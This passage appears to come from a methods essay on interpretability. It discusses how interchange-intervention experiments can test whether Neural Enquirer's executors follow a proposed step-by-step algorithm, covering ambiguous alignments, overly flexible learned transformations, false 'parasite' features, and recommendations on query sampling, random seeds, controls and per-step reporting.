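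Another response is to include swaps in training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network on interchange interventions so that its internal states follow a chosen algorithm. Training an executor this way would guide it more strictly than step-by-step training, because rewarding correct answers after swaps would affect how it uses the stored result and not just its attention weights. But this would produce a new network, so its success would not show how Yin and colleagues' executors worked.

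### More than one algorithm can fit

Even perfect results may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms with different intermediate steps, and both fitted the network perfectly. Across the two algorithms, they counted 159 ways to match variables to groups of neurons. In a larger set of experiments, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match.

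The Athens test is less exposed to this problem because the claim specifies where each result should be, so the researchers would not search through groups of neurons for a match. The fourth swap could still be ambiguous. London's row annotation might hold both its own year and the limit of 2016 without the two having been compared. Executor-4 could then make the comparison, and the swap would give the United Kingdom just as if Executor-3 had done the filtering.

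Méloux and colleagues discuss whether such ambiguity matters. On a practical view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Someone who only wants to predict how the network will respond to edited tables doesn't need to know which executor makes the comparison. But an attention map is supposed to show what each step does, so the difference matters here. If the swaps cannot distinguish the two accounts, they show at most that the information needed for the filter is in place by the end of Executor-3.

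### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

The swaps described so far copy whole annotations, but researchers may also want to find the part of an annotation that holds the year. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a transformation of the annotation vector until swapping part of the transformed vector has the predicted effect. However, the transformation may learn to do the task itself.

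Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the transformation is unrestricted. One assumption is that the network's internal states preserve all the information in the input. In their experiments, the method reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights, even though those models could not do the task, which was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

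The usual safeguard is to allow only linear transformations. In the same experiments, the results for linear transformations followed the model's actual ability much more closely. But a linear method could miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model but cites one from small recurrent networks.

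Linear transformations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Its internal states may also distinguish "man" from "woman", although the model doesn't use that difference to choose the verb. A linear transformation can still link this difference to the verb choice, so that swapping the gender changes the verb. Experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition found such false features.

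The same could happen with a table annotation. Values along one direction might differ between questions about Athens and Sydney without having any effect, while another direction pushes the answer from Australia to the United States. A trained transformation could combine the two directions and appear to have found the year. Copying the whole annotation avoids this problem because it requires no training, so it is the better first test, although it cannot show which of the 20 numbers hold the year.

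If researchers train a transformation, they should test it on cities that were not in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible transformation failed. Neural Enquirer is well suited to this test because it handles unseen names almost as well as familiar ones, so a transformation that has located the year should also work for a new city.

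### Queries, seeds and separate steps

A single question on a single table could give the predicted results by luck, so the test should use several hundred nested queries, with tables chosen so that the rival accounts predict different answers. With 500 queries, the margin of error for a percentage is at most about four points. The researchers should write down the predictions before running the network, since with enough rival accounts almost any result would fit one of them.

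The sample should include both queries that the network answers correctly and queries that it answers wrongly. For the end-to-end network, the edits to Athens's year would show how often it uses the condition. Its accuracy cannot show this, because ignoring the condition gives the right answer about half the time.

Researchers should also repeat the whole test on networks trained from different random starting points. Madsen and colleagues stress that models with the same accuracy can work in different ways, so a result from one network may not hold for others of the same design. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. As a control, researchers should run the same swaps on an untrained network, particularly if they train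 a transformation.

Results should be reported separately for each step. If each of the four swaps worked on 90% of queries and the failures were independent, all four would work on only 66%. An average of 90% would hide this, and could also hide a step that failed much more often than the others.

The researchers should also record the weight on the expected field for every query and step. They could then check whether swaps work more often where the map is clear than where it is scattered. If swaps worked equally often in both cases, the executors might well be following the steps, but the clarity of the map would not help predict when they did.
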